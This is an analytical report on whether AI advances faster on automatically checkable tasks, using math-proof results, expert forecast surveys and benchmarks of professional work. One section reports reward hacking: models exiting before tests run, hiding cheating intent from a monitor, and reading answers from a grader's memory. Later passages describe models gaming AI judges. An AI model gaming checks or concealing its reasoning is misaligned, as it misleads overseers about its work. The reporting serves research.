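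*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) records that Anthropic's model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic also formalized the proof in Lean, which checked its steps. Copies of the model compared the Lean proof with the printed one, which is a matter of judgement. The title of Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) is somewhat misleading because it leaves out Lean's check. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs.

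Many experts had expected that no algorithm could take much less than *n*² steps to find three numbers in a list of *n* that add to zero. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reproduces a note that Gasarch wrote about two years earlier on this hypothesis and a similar one. His first reason for believing that no such algorithm exists was that many people had tried and failed to find one, though he added that this was not mathematical evidence. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams) presented a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps, based on a proof by an Anthropic model.

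### Formal and informal proof

At the 2025 Olympiad, neither Lean nor ordinary language gave AI systems a clear lead. The silver medal in 2024 had depended on Lean, but the best-known gold results of 2025 came from models that wrote ordinary proofs. The company Harmonic also reached gold standard that year with proofs in Lean. If exact checks explain AI's progress in mathematics, one might expect systems that use Lean to have stayed ahead, because a computer can check a Lean proof perfectly, whereas an ordinary proof needs a human reader or a learned grader.

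One reason is that people have written far more ordinary mathematics than Lean code, which gives a model more to imitate. Formal proof can also require a lot of extra work. In *Complexity and Lean*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) describe a short proof that Fortnow had published without stating one step because it was so obvious. The step was that if a computer can do one calculation quickly, it can also quickly do a simple combination of several such calculations. Proving this in Lean is very complicated. Fortnow was explaining why some of OpenAI's results had no Lean proof, but OpenAI posted a Lean proof of one of them before he published the explanation.

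Models that practise only on final answers may not learn to write proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov et al., 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest, with experts marking the full solutions. Most of the models scored under 5%, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 25%. Several of the models did well in competitions that require only a final answer, which supports the idea that models learn what the check rewards.

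Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had models that could write gold-standard proofs. OpenAI's Alexander Wei (not the Jason Wei of verifier's law) said this had required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards". So there was a gap between a checkable part of mathematics and a closely related part that people had to judge, but it lasted months rather than decades. Proofs may be an unusually easy case, because experts nearly always eventually agree on whether a proof is correct.

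### Finding, explaining and choosing

Mathematicians also explain results and decide which questions are worth asking, and no program can reliably grade either task. Comparing these tasks with finding proofs is a fairer test than comparing chess with conversation, because the same models do all three mathematical tasks.

Explanation does seem to lag behind proof. Fortnow (2026), in *Reading Messy Proofs*, reports complaints that OpenAI's October papers were badly written. He recalls that as a student he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". Training against a proof checker rewards only the steps. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes how the company asked outside experts to organise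 groups to study them. The public page for Anthropic's 3-SAT paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

Fortnow points out that human first drafts are often unclear too, and that a proof may be hard to explain simply because it is new. He also thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, even if it may be worse at finding them. If so, the two skills are partly separate, and effort or style of training could explain some of the lag. Fortnow once had Claude work out and write up a proof of his own that would have taken him a long time.

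People still choose most of the problems. Epoch AI relied on the mathematician Thomas Bloom to pick significant ones for its benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Another of its benchmarks accepts an open problem only if a computer can verify a solution, but the significance ratings are based on mathematicians' opinions, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Such benchmarks can't measure whether AI would have thought to ask these questions itself.

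Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose research directions, but they usually supplied the specific question themselves and asked for help refining or evaluating it. This shows how scientists like to work, and is only weak evidence that AI chooses research questions badly. A good test would let AI choose its own questions and ask experts some years later which questions had mattered, without telling them whether AI or a person had chosen each one. This would take too long for developers to use as a score in everyday training.

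### Passing the check without doing the task

The advantages also show how reward hacking spreads. Suppose that one of eight attempts at a programming task solves it properly, two pass by exploiting flaws in the tests, and five fail. All three passing attempts have an advantage of +1.29, so training reinforces each exploit as strongly as the real solution. If the exploit works on every task while real solutions work on only some, the exploit will become more common.

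*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a model that, during training at OpenAI, learned to pass its tests by making the program exit before they ran. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, so another model could detect the cheating by reading that reasoning. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model learned to hide them and kept cheating.

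Finished models cheat as well. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt, o3 was supposed to make a program faster but instead wrote code that found the correct answer in the grader's memory and returned it. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and its answer was no each time, so the problem was not simply that o3 misunderstood the task.

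*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by changing tests so that they contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification can't pass, so any pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of these problems. Models were told to follow the specification when it conflicted with the tests, so the passes were not just the result of confusion about which to follow.

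More tests make cheating harder, but they only cover what someone thought to test, and code that passes them all may still fail human review. Lean avoids most of these problems in mathematics because its kernel rejects any proof with a missing step, but it can't check whether someone has stated the right theorem. In November 2025 Harmonic's system produced a valid Lean proof of a statement listed as Erdős problem 124. But the listed wording described an easier question than the one mathematicians had been unable to solve, and it took people who knew the problem's history to notice.

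## Scoring the 32 milestones of the 2016 expert survey

Chess, conversation and Olympiad mathematics are a biased sample of tasks, because people tend to remember the milestones that AI reached. A better test uses a list written before anyone knew the outcomes. A 2016 survey of AI researchers provides one, with 32 tasks ranging from winning at poker to folding laundry.

### What the experts forecast

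*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 replied. Each respondent saw four tasks chosen at random, so the forecast for each task comes from only 24 to 52 people.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording. A task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it wanted to. Some respondents estimated the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Answers to the two versions should agree but often did not. For an AI song good enough for the US top 40, people who named years gave ten years for a 50% chance, while people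 who named probabilities gave a 27.5% chance within ten years.

The gradings below use the version with years. Its median dates for a 50% chance of reaching each milestone range from 2019, for winning the World Series of Poker, to 2066, for proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals.

### Ten fallen by February 2023

Levermore (2023) graded all 32 tasks about six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as "feasible" if a laboratory could do the work within a year, so he compared the results with what the experts had expected within five and a half years. He judged that 10 tasks had been achieved, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and that the experts had expected about 9. Progress was faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

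Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The experts gave poker a 90% chance of being achieved by the cut-off, so its success adds 0.01 to the total. They gave simple Python code a chance of between 10% and 50%, which he rounded down to 10%, so its success adds 0.81.

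After such rounding, one task had a forecast of 90%, seven had 50% and the other 24 had 10%. Poker fell, and so did six of the 24, which gives

(0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01)/32 = 0.21

Levermore calculated that the score would have been 0.29 if the experts had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner, and about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times later. So the experts got the overall pace about right.

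The experts were much worse at predicting which tasks would fall. Giving every task the same 28% chance, which adds up to the expected nine successes, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Rounding explains little of this poor result, since estimating each probability by interpolating between the experts' dates also gives 0.22. The score rose to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

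### Sorting the tasks by how people judge them

The table sorts the 32 tasks into kinds. Neither AI Impacts nor Levermore sorted them this way. This report did so already knowing which tasks had fallen, so the choices are worth checking for hindsight bias. "Judged" means human-judged. "Physical" tasks need a robot. "Slow" tasks have a clear result, but only after the public has bought or listened to the work.

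The last three columns cover other explanations, for comparison with checkability. "Text" means the output is text, code or formulas. "Examples" means developers in 2016 could have collected very many worked examples, and the question allows a system to learn from them. "Product" means large companies already offered a weaker version of the service in 2016.

| Task | Kind | Years to 50% chance | Fallen by February 2023 | Text | Examples | Product |
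|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | Checkable | 3 | Yes | – | – | – |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | Checkable | 4 | No | – | – | – |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | Checkable | 4.5 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | Checkable | 5 | No | – | Yes | – |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | Checkable | 5 | No | – | – | – |
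| Learn to sort very long lists | Checkable | 5 | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Answer simple factual questions | Checkable | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognise an object after one labelled image | Checkable | 8 | No | – | – | Yes |
| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | Checkable | 8.5 | No | – | – | – |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | Checkable | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
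| Play a random computer game after ten minutes | Checkable | 10 | No | – | – | – |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Checkable | 10 | No | – | – | – |
| Write simple, readable Python code | Checkable | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Work out the laws of a virtual world | Checkable | 10 | No | Yes | – | – |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | Checkable | 35 | No | Yes | – | – |
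| Think up and prove theorems for top journals | Checkable | 50 | No | Yes | – | – |
| Provide telephone banking | Judged | 6 | No | – | – | Yes |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | Judged | 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | Judged | 7 | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | Judged | 10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
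| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | Judged | 10 | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | Judged | 10 | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | Judged | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | Judged | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a convincing new Taylor Swift song | Judged | 10 | No | – | Yes | – |
| Explain a machine's moves in any game | Judged | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
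| Translate a newly discovered language from one parallel text | Judged | 20 | No | Yes | – | – |
| Fold laundry | Physical | 5.5 | No | – | – | – |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km as a two-legged robot | Physical | 10 | No | – | – | – |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Physical | 10 | No | – | – | – |
| Compose a top-40 song | Slow | 10 | No | – | Yes | – |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | Slow | 30 | No | Yes | Yes | – |

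By February 2023, 6 of the 16 checkable tasks had fallen (38%), compared with 4 of the 11 judged tasks (36%) and none of the other 5. Pairing every checkable task with every judged one is another way to test the claim about order. In 42 of the 176 pairs, only the checkable task had fallen, and in 40 only the judged one had. In the other 94, both tasks had fallen or neither had, so those pairs don't show which fell first.

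Overall, the experts didn't think the checkable tasks were harder. Their median forecast was 8.25 years for the checkable tasks and 10 years for the judged ones. In the version of the survey that asked for probabilities, the median chance of a task being achieved within ten years was 50% for checkable tasks and 40% for judged ones.

The forecasts also allow a rough adjustment for difficulty. The experts gave the history essay a 10% chance of being achieved within two years and a 50% chance within seven, which implies about 38% within five and a half years. Adding up such estimates gives 5.9 expected successes among the checkable tasks and 2.3 among the judged ones. The actual numbers were 6 and 4, so checkable tasks fell about as often as the experts expected and judged tasks somewhat more often. This only tests whether checkability helped more than the experts already assumed, since some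 of them probably took it into account.

### Changing the doubtful grades

The near-tie depends on grading choices about which reasonable people would differ. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades the same list and agrees with all ten of Levermore's successes, but adds the history essay, which it dates to 2023. This would put the judged tasks slightly ahead, with 5 of 11.

Levermore had left the essay milestone out of his analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, because he could find no public case of a whole ChatGPT essay getting high marks. In the comments under an online copy, a reader described asking ChatGPT how whaling affected the industrial revolution, the survey's example question. A history teacher gave the resulting essay 5 out of 9, a strong pass for a British pupil aged 14 to 16 but not a high mark. Levermore replied that GPT-4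 probably did meet the standard. Adding the essay milestone raises the experts' Brier score to 0.24, close to the score for answering 50% every time.

Two of the checkable successes are also open to doubt. In the Python question, the system is supposed to get only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, but language models had already been trained on a great deal of code, including sorting programs. In the sorting question, the system must learn to sort without being given the form of the solution, and a strict judge might want stronger evidence that one has done so. If neither success counts and the essay does, the score is 4 of 16 (25%) for checkable tasks and 5 of 11 (45%) for judged ones.

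Other choices strengthen the case for checkability. AlphaStar met the StarCraft milestone if "the best" means professionals in general and reading the screen doesn't matter. The Putnam competition could count as judged because examiners mark written proofs, and the theorems could too because editors decide what is worth publishing. Producing a new view of a filmed scene could count as checkable because a program can compare it with real footage from that angle. Explaining game moves could count as unmet because nobody had shown that ChatGPT could explain good moves in *any* game that machines play well, as the question requires. With all these changes, 8 of 15 checkable tasks (53%) and 2 of 12 judged tasks (17%) had fallen. If the tasks were independent, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in nine (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.11).

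A better reason to adjust the figures is that four of the checkable questions limit practice. They require skill at Go after no more games than a professional has played, at Atari games after 20 minutes, at an unfamiliar game after ten minutes, and at recognising an object after one labelled image. These limits stop a system from making full use of the clear criterion. None of the four had been achieved. Without them, 6 of 12 checkable tasks had been achieved (50%). The four failures count against the claim that a clear criterion is enough, but they are little evidence against verifier's law.

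### What has fallen since

In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model might have seen some solutions. But an AI system got full marks on the new Olympiad problems of July 2026, so memorized solutions are unlikely to explain such skill. The Putnam milestone therefore fell within about ten years, rather than the 35 the experts expected. Respondents to the other version of the question had given it a 5% chance of falling within ten years.

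The theorem milestone has fallen in part. It asks for AI that "routinely and autonomously" proves theorems fit for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". By October 2026 AI had settled open problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, about 40 years before the forecast date of 2066. But people had posed most of those problems, so the requirement to think up the theorems is still in doubt. (Combining both versions of the survey gives the earlier dates of about 2050 and 2060, still decades too late.)

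With the essay and the Putnam added, AI has achieved at least 7 of the 16 checkable tasks (44%) and at least 5 of the 11 judged ones (45%). Counting the theorems would raise the checkable share to 50%.

The other tasks remain ungraded after February 2023, though AI may now be able to do some of them. The language models of 2026 can probably translate as well as an untrained bilingual, but dating that milestone would require a public test covering "most types of text" and "most popular languages", as the question specifies. Public tests would also be needed to show when a robot could fold laundry as fast as a shop worker, or when listeners could no longer tell a synthetic voice from an actor's. Grading these tasks on general impressions of AI progress instead would probably favour the ones that get the most publicity.

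The mathematics results matter more for the size of the experts' errors than for the count. The experts expected the Putnam milestone 28 years after the history essay, but it came less than three years after. Their forecast for Angry Birds was too early. The checkable group therefore contains the experts' largest known errors in both directions. Knowing that a computer could check the answers would have been a good reason for an earlier Putnam forecast, but it would not have improved the Angry Birds forecast.

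### Asking again in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost identical questions. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 738 researchers replied, 17% of those contacted. These experts had six more years of evidence than the 2016 respondents, and they were looking only a short way ahead, since ChatGPT came out a few months later.

They did much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the new forecasts and none that came late or on time. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Alexander left out transcription and the filmed scene, although he had counted both as successes when he graded the 2016 forecasts. Some of the nine had already happened by the time of the survey. Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median expert in 2022 expected AI to be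 able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Within about four months of the survey's end, ChatGPT met five more milestones that the experts had expected to take four to ten years.

The correlation between the order the experts forecast in 2022 and the order in which the tasks were achieved was only about 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method, so the forecasts accounted for about 1% to 4% of the variation in the actual order. This is partly because the experts gave many tasks the same date. Half of the 32 tasks had a median forecast of 2027, as did the median task in both the checkable and the judged group.

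Alexander suggests that experts who haven't thought hard about a task choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. If so, an answer of "about six years" could be accurate when given in 2016 and badly wrong when given in 2022. The evidence partly supports him. The median forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, half the six-year shift expected if experts had given the same number of years each time. Dates for checkable tasks slipped more than those for judged tasks (a median of 4.25 years against 2), largely because the experts postponed most of the games. They moved the two mathematics milestones earlier, the Putnam from 2051 to 2027 and the theorems from 2066 to 2037. The new Putnam date was wrong by only a year or two.

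This makes the success of the 2016 forecasts look partly like luck. The experts' prediction of exactly 2023 for the history essay, which especially impressed Alexander, comes only from respondents who named years. When Grace and colleagues combined both versions of the question, the date was 2026.

The third survey took place in October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports around 250 estimates per task, several times as many as in 2016, so random error should be smaller. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier.

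One of the seven new tasks in that survey was solving a long-standing mathematical problem without further human input. Respondents expected AI to write a bestseller about 20 years before it could solve such a problem or produce publishable theorems. Grace and colleagues note that this forecast continued the pattern of the time, when AI did well on English tests and badly at competition mathematics. But by October 2026 an Anthropic model had found the core of a fast algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input. The experts therefore had the order backwards, unless an AI-written novel had already reached the bestseller list undetected. This is some evidence for checkability as a predictor, because considering it would have given the experts a reason to doubt that AI would stay better at writing than at mathematics.

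Grace and colleagues doubt that their respondents are accurate forecasters. The respondents disagreed widely, and small changes in question wording moved the answers by years. Averaging over more people reduces random error but can't correct an assumption that most respondents share.

### Other explanations on the same list

Checkability does no better than its rivals at separating the tasks that had fallen by February 2023. These figures compare the tasks that have each feature with all the others on the list:

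| Feature | Fallen, with the feature | Fallen, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 6 of 16 (38%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Output is text, code or formulas | 6 of 14 (43%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Many examples available | 9 of 17 (53%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| No physical action | 10 of 29 (34%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Companies already sold or offered a version | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |

The gap for checkability comes almost entirely from the five physical and slow tasks, none of which had fallen. The three physical tasks fit the idea that AI struggles with physical work, but they are weak evidence for it. If 10 of the 32 tasks fell at random, there would be a 31% chance that none of those three fell.

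Commercial effort is hard to measure from the outside. A product that existed in 2016 shows that companies saw a market then, but not how much they spent afterwards. Coding assistants became a large business only later, so the table doesn't count the Python task as commercial, even though money surely helped. Money may also explain why so few games had fallen. Only one of the seven checkable games, poker, had fallen, compared with five of the other nine checkable tasks. No company sells a program that plays Angry Birds, and the leading laboratories put much more of their effort into language after AlphaStar.

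Producing text seems to have helped mainly because people have written so much of it. Ten of the 14 text tasks had many examples, and those ten included all six that had fallen. The four with few examples were the newly discovered language, the virtual world and the two mathematics tasks. Among tasks with other kinds of output, 3 of the 7 with many examples had fallen, compared with 1 of the 11 with few.

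Abundant examples separate the tasks best, but the coding for this feature is also the easiest to bias. Nearly everyone now believes that language models succeeded because they learned from so much text, which makes it tempting to code a task as having many examples if AI did well on it. Someone could argue that Putnam-style problems and solutions were plentiful in 2016, or that good explanations of game moves were not. Recoding the explanations as lacking abundant examples would cut the gap from 46 percentage points to 37, still the widest in the table.

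The availability of examples also helps explain why checkability looked like such a weak predictor. Only 6 of the 16 checkable tasks had many examples, compared with 9 of the 11 judged tasks. Among the tasks with many examples, 5 of the 6 checkable ones had fallen, but only 4 of the 9 judged ones. This is the best evidence for checkability on the list, but the numbers are tiny and the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.29). Counting the essay as fallen narrows the difference to 5 of 6 against 5 of 9.

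The tasks with few examples support the same conclusion. Only two of them, poker and the Putnam, are known to have fallen. Both are checkable, so practice could make up for some of the missing examples. Telephone banking and the newly discovered language had neither many public examples nor an easy check, and neither had fallen by February 2023. So a forecaster might do better to ask whether a task has examples, a check that allows practice, or both, than to ask only whether success is clear. But this idea comes from the same 32 outcomes, so it needs testing on a new list.

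### Why checkable successes are easier to see

Milestones with checkable success criteria can usually be dated. Pluribus beat professionals at poker over a recorded number of hands, and anyone could read the result. The essay milestone had no such date. Pupils were handing in work written by ChatGPT within weeks of its release, but Levermore and Alexander could still disagree about whether AI had met the standard.

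Suppose that by some date AI has mastered 40% of checkable tasks and 40% of judged ones. If people notice 90% of the checkable successes but only half of the judged ones, the recorded rates will be 36% and 20%, and checkable tasks will seem to fall almost twice as often even though the true rates are equal. This bias favours the claim that checkable tasks fall first, so the near-tie on the 2016 list is stronger evidence against that claim than it would be without the bias.

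Milestones that appear on lists are not a random sample either. Second Thoughts argues that people who want to measure something important, such as reasoning, often substitute something easier to score, such as chess, which then turns out to be easier for AI too. When a program passes the test, people see how it works, decide that the test never needed real intelligence, and propose another. Of the essay's own proposed tests, only the Putnam competition and the laundry robot met all its standards.

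The same bias weakens Wei's argument from benchmarks. If nine in ten benchmarks are checkable, then about nine in ten solved benchmarks will be checkable, even if being easy to check doesn't help AI. The relevant comparison is between the share of checkable tasks that AI has solved and the share of uncheckable ones. On the 2016 list, 6 of the 10 fallen tasks were checkable, but this gives the claim little support because 16 of all 32 tasks were checkable to begin with. Without the physical and slow tasks, the share was 16 of 27, or 59%, almost the same as the 60% among the fallen tasks.

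This problem affects the 2016 list less than a collection of benchmarks, because the list includes tasks involving songs, essays and telephone calls. But its designers developed the questions through interviews with machine learning researchers, and many of the tasks were research topics at the time. The designers may have chosen games because existing programs had failed at them in interesting ways, which would make the checkable tasks unusually hard.

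The milestones also require different levels of performance, which biases the comparison against checkable tasks. A very high standard is easier to set when success is easy to measure. The Go, StarCraft, Angry Birds and Putnam milestones all require AI to match or beat the top human players or entrants. The translation milestone requires only the level of someone with no training in translation, and the one on uncertain topics requires only "good answers". A fairer list would set both kinds of task at the same level, such as that of a typical professional. Nobody knows whether this bias is larger or smaller than the bias towards noticing checkable successes.

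### How much 32 tasks can show

With only 16 tasks in one group and 11 in the other, chance could greatly affect the comparison. The observed difference between the checkable and judged tasks in February 2023 was about 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −36 to +38. This result is compatible with a large advantage for either kind. If the true rates were 50% and 30%, a study would need about 90 independent tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

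The tasks are not independent, which makes matters worse. The same language models answer factual questions, discuss open-ended ones and write history essays, so these successes are closer to one event than to several. If *n* tasks have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they tell us as much about the success rate as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent tasks. For the 11 judged tasks, a correlation of 0.3 would give 11/4, or fewer than three. The real correlation is unknown, but Alexander's finding that ChatGPT alone met five milestones suggests that it isn't small.

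The list tests strong claims better than weak ones. It disproves the claim that every checkable task falls before any judged one, because AI could answer questions with no definite answer before it could match the best Putnam entrants. But among tasks of similar difficulty that allow plenty of practice, a modest advantage for checkable ones could easily exist without showing up in these results.

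## Work that people must judge

Developers can use the same program to train a model on a checkable task and to measure it, but a person has to judge a legal memo or a short story. AI had met the judged milestones on the 2016 list about as often as the checkable ones, though many of the judged ones set a low standard. Experts have since compared AI's work directly with that of professionals, and how far AI lags depends heavily on how they grade the work.

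### Comparisons, rubrics and model judges

In a blind comparison, an expert sees a professional's work and a model's work for the same brief and picks the better one without knowing which is which. The expert isn't told because people may mark down work that they know a machine produced. Developers can also produce a training reward by having a model's attempts compared with one another. If one of eight attempts beats five of the other seven, it scores 5/7, and developers can use that score in training as they would use one from an exact check. Experts are too slow to make all these comparisons, so a learned grader usually makes most of them, as it did for InstructGPT.

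A rubric is a list of specific criteria, each worth some points. If criterion *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and *c*ᵢ is 1 when an attempt meets it and 0 when it does not, the reward is

*r* = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Suppose a business memo earns 5 points for the right sales figure, 3 for naming the main risk and 2 for fitting on one page. A one-page memo with the right figure but no mention of the risk gets 7 out of 10 points, or 0.7. An expert writes the rubric once, and a model can apply it to any number of attempts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used rubric scores to train a model on medical questions. On a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, it did up to about 30% better than a model trained on a judge's single overall score. But a memo can meet every criterion and still be useless if the rubric leaves out something important.

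A model judge is a language model that developers prompt to score an attempt or to choose the better of two. It is the cheapest option and the easiest to mislead. Some judges favour longer answers, or whichever answer comes first. Developers can offset the second bias by running each comparison in both orders. When the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model in 2025, the model judged its own attempts at open-ended tasks. Moonshot had to add rules against opening with praise for the user and against explaining why the answer was good, because both had become ways to win points. The company also warned that its criteria might favour confident answers even when the question was ambiguous.

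### What a noisy judge costs

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task and a judge picks the best. Measure quality in standard deviations, with the average attempt at 0. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 16 attempts is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge gains that much. Now suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error whose spread is *k* times the spread of quality. The expected gain becomes

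1.77/√(1 + *k*²)

| Spread of the judge's error (*k*) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.43 |

With *k* = 2, using the judge still gives nearly half the gain of using a perfect one, so even a poor judge can be worth using. But the winning attempt's average score is 3.95, of which 0.79 is quality and 3.16 is error, so measuring progress by the judge's scores would overestimate it by a factor of five.

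Developers can make up for noise by generating more attempts, but they would need about 15,000 attempts instead of 16 to gain 1.77 with the noisy judge. Averaging several judges is much more efficient. If 16 judges make independent errors of this size, the error in their average has a spread of only 0.5, and the gain from 16 attempts rises to 1.58.

### Why shared errors are worse

As with exam marks, averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share. If 16 judges make identical errors, the gain stays at 0.79. If half of the error variance is shared, the gain can't exceed 1.02, however many judges there are.

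Shared errors do harm when they favour some attempts over others for bad reasons, because the model can learn to produce whatever earns the undeserved points. A judge who gives every attempt ten extra points does no such harm, because the same attempt still wins and training subtracts the group's average score anyway.

More searching can then make the results worse. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a trick that makes every judge choose it, and that these attempts are of average quality. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one contains the trick is less than 2%, and the expected gain with the noisy judge is still about 0.78. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is 63%, and the expected gain falls to about 0.53. It would have been 1.45 without the trick.

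*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that leading models, when checking answers against a reference solution, often accepted a single colon or an empty opening such as "Thought process:" as correct. The researchers noticed the problem when a model they were training began to produce little except such responses.

Judges who make the same mistakes still agree with each other, so agreement alone can't show how often they are right. In the study that introduced GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, two experts agreed about 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with experts about 66% of the time. Leaving ties aside, 71% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time if their mistakes were independent. If both experts favored attractive formatting, they could be right less often and still agree 71% of the time.

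### Office work against professionals

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy, and 220 of the tasks are public (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). Professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's version with a professional's without knowing which was which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model won or tied.

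In September 2025, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans* reported that GPT-4o scored 13.7% and that GPT-5, released about 15 months later, scored nearly three times as much. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% by December, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. So AI models began to match professionals on these judged tasks less than a year after reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

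Counting ties as successes inflates the score a little. If a fifth of comparisons end in a tie, a model as good as the professionals would score 60% rather than 50%. GPT-5.2 still scored well above that. A more serious limitation is that each task comes with a full brief and the necessary files, whereas in most offices, finding out what the client really wants is part of the job.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study and covers a wider range of work. It took tasks from O\*NET, the database that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used in 2018, and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Forty-one models answered about 12,000 examples of these tasks. In more than 60,000 evaluations, people with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how they thought a manager would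 see them.

| Standard, with no further editing | Share of answers that met it |
|---|---|
| At least good enough to use (7 or more) | 60% |
| At least as good as an average worker (8 or more) | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27% |

These averages include old and small models. For the leading models, the share of usable answers on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. In the latter field, the study included only tasks with a substantial text component.

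The success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when tasks took people ten times as long, whereas earlier studies of mostly checkable software tasks had found a steep fall. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving gradually across many kinds of work instead of suddenly mastering one kind after another. But noisy ratings could explain some of the difference from the earlier studies. If raters gave the wrong verdict a fifth of the time at random, true success rates of 95% on short tasks and 20% on long ones would appear as 77% and 32%. The raters also had to imagine an average worker's answer, while GDPval's experts could see a real one.

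Mertens and colleagues expect leading models to produce usable answers to 88–97% of such tasks by 2030 if the trend continues. They treat this range as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

### Freelance projects and lenient AI judges

AI does much worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and product design. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. When the index appeared in 2025, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, about twice Claude Opus 4.8's score.

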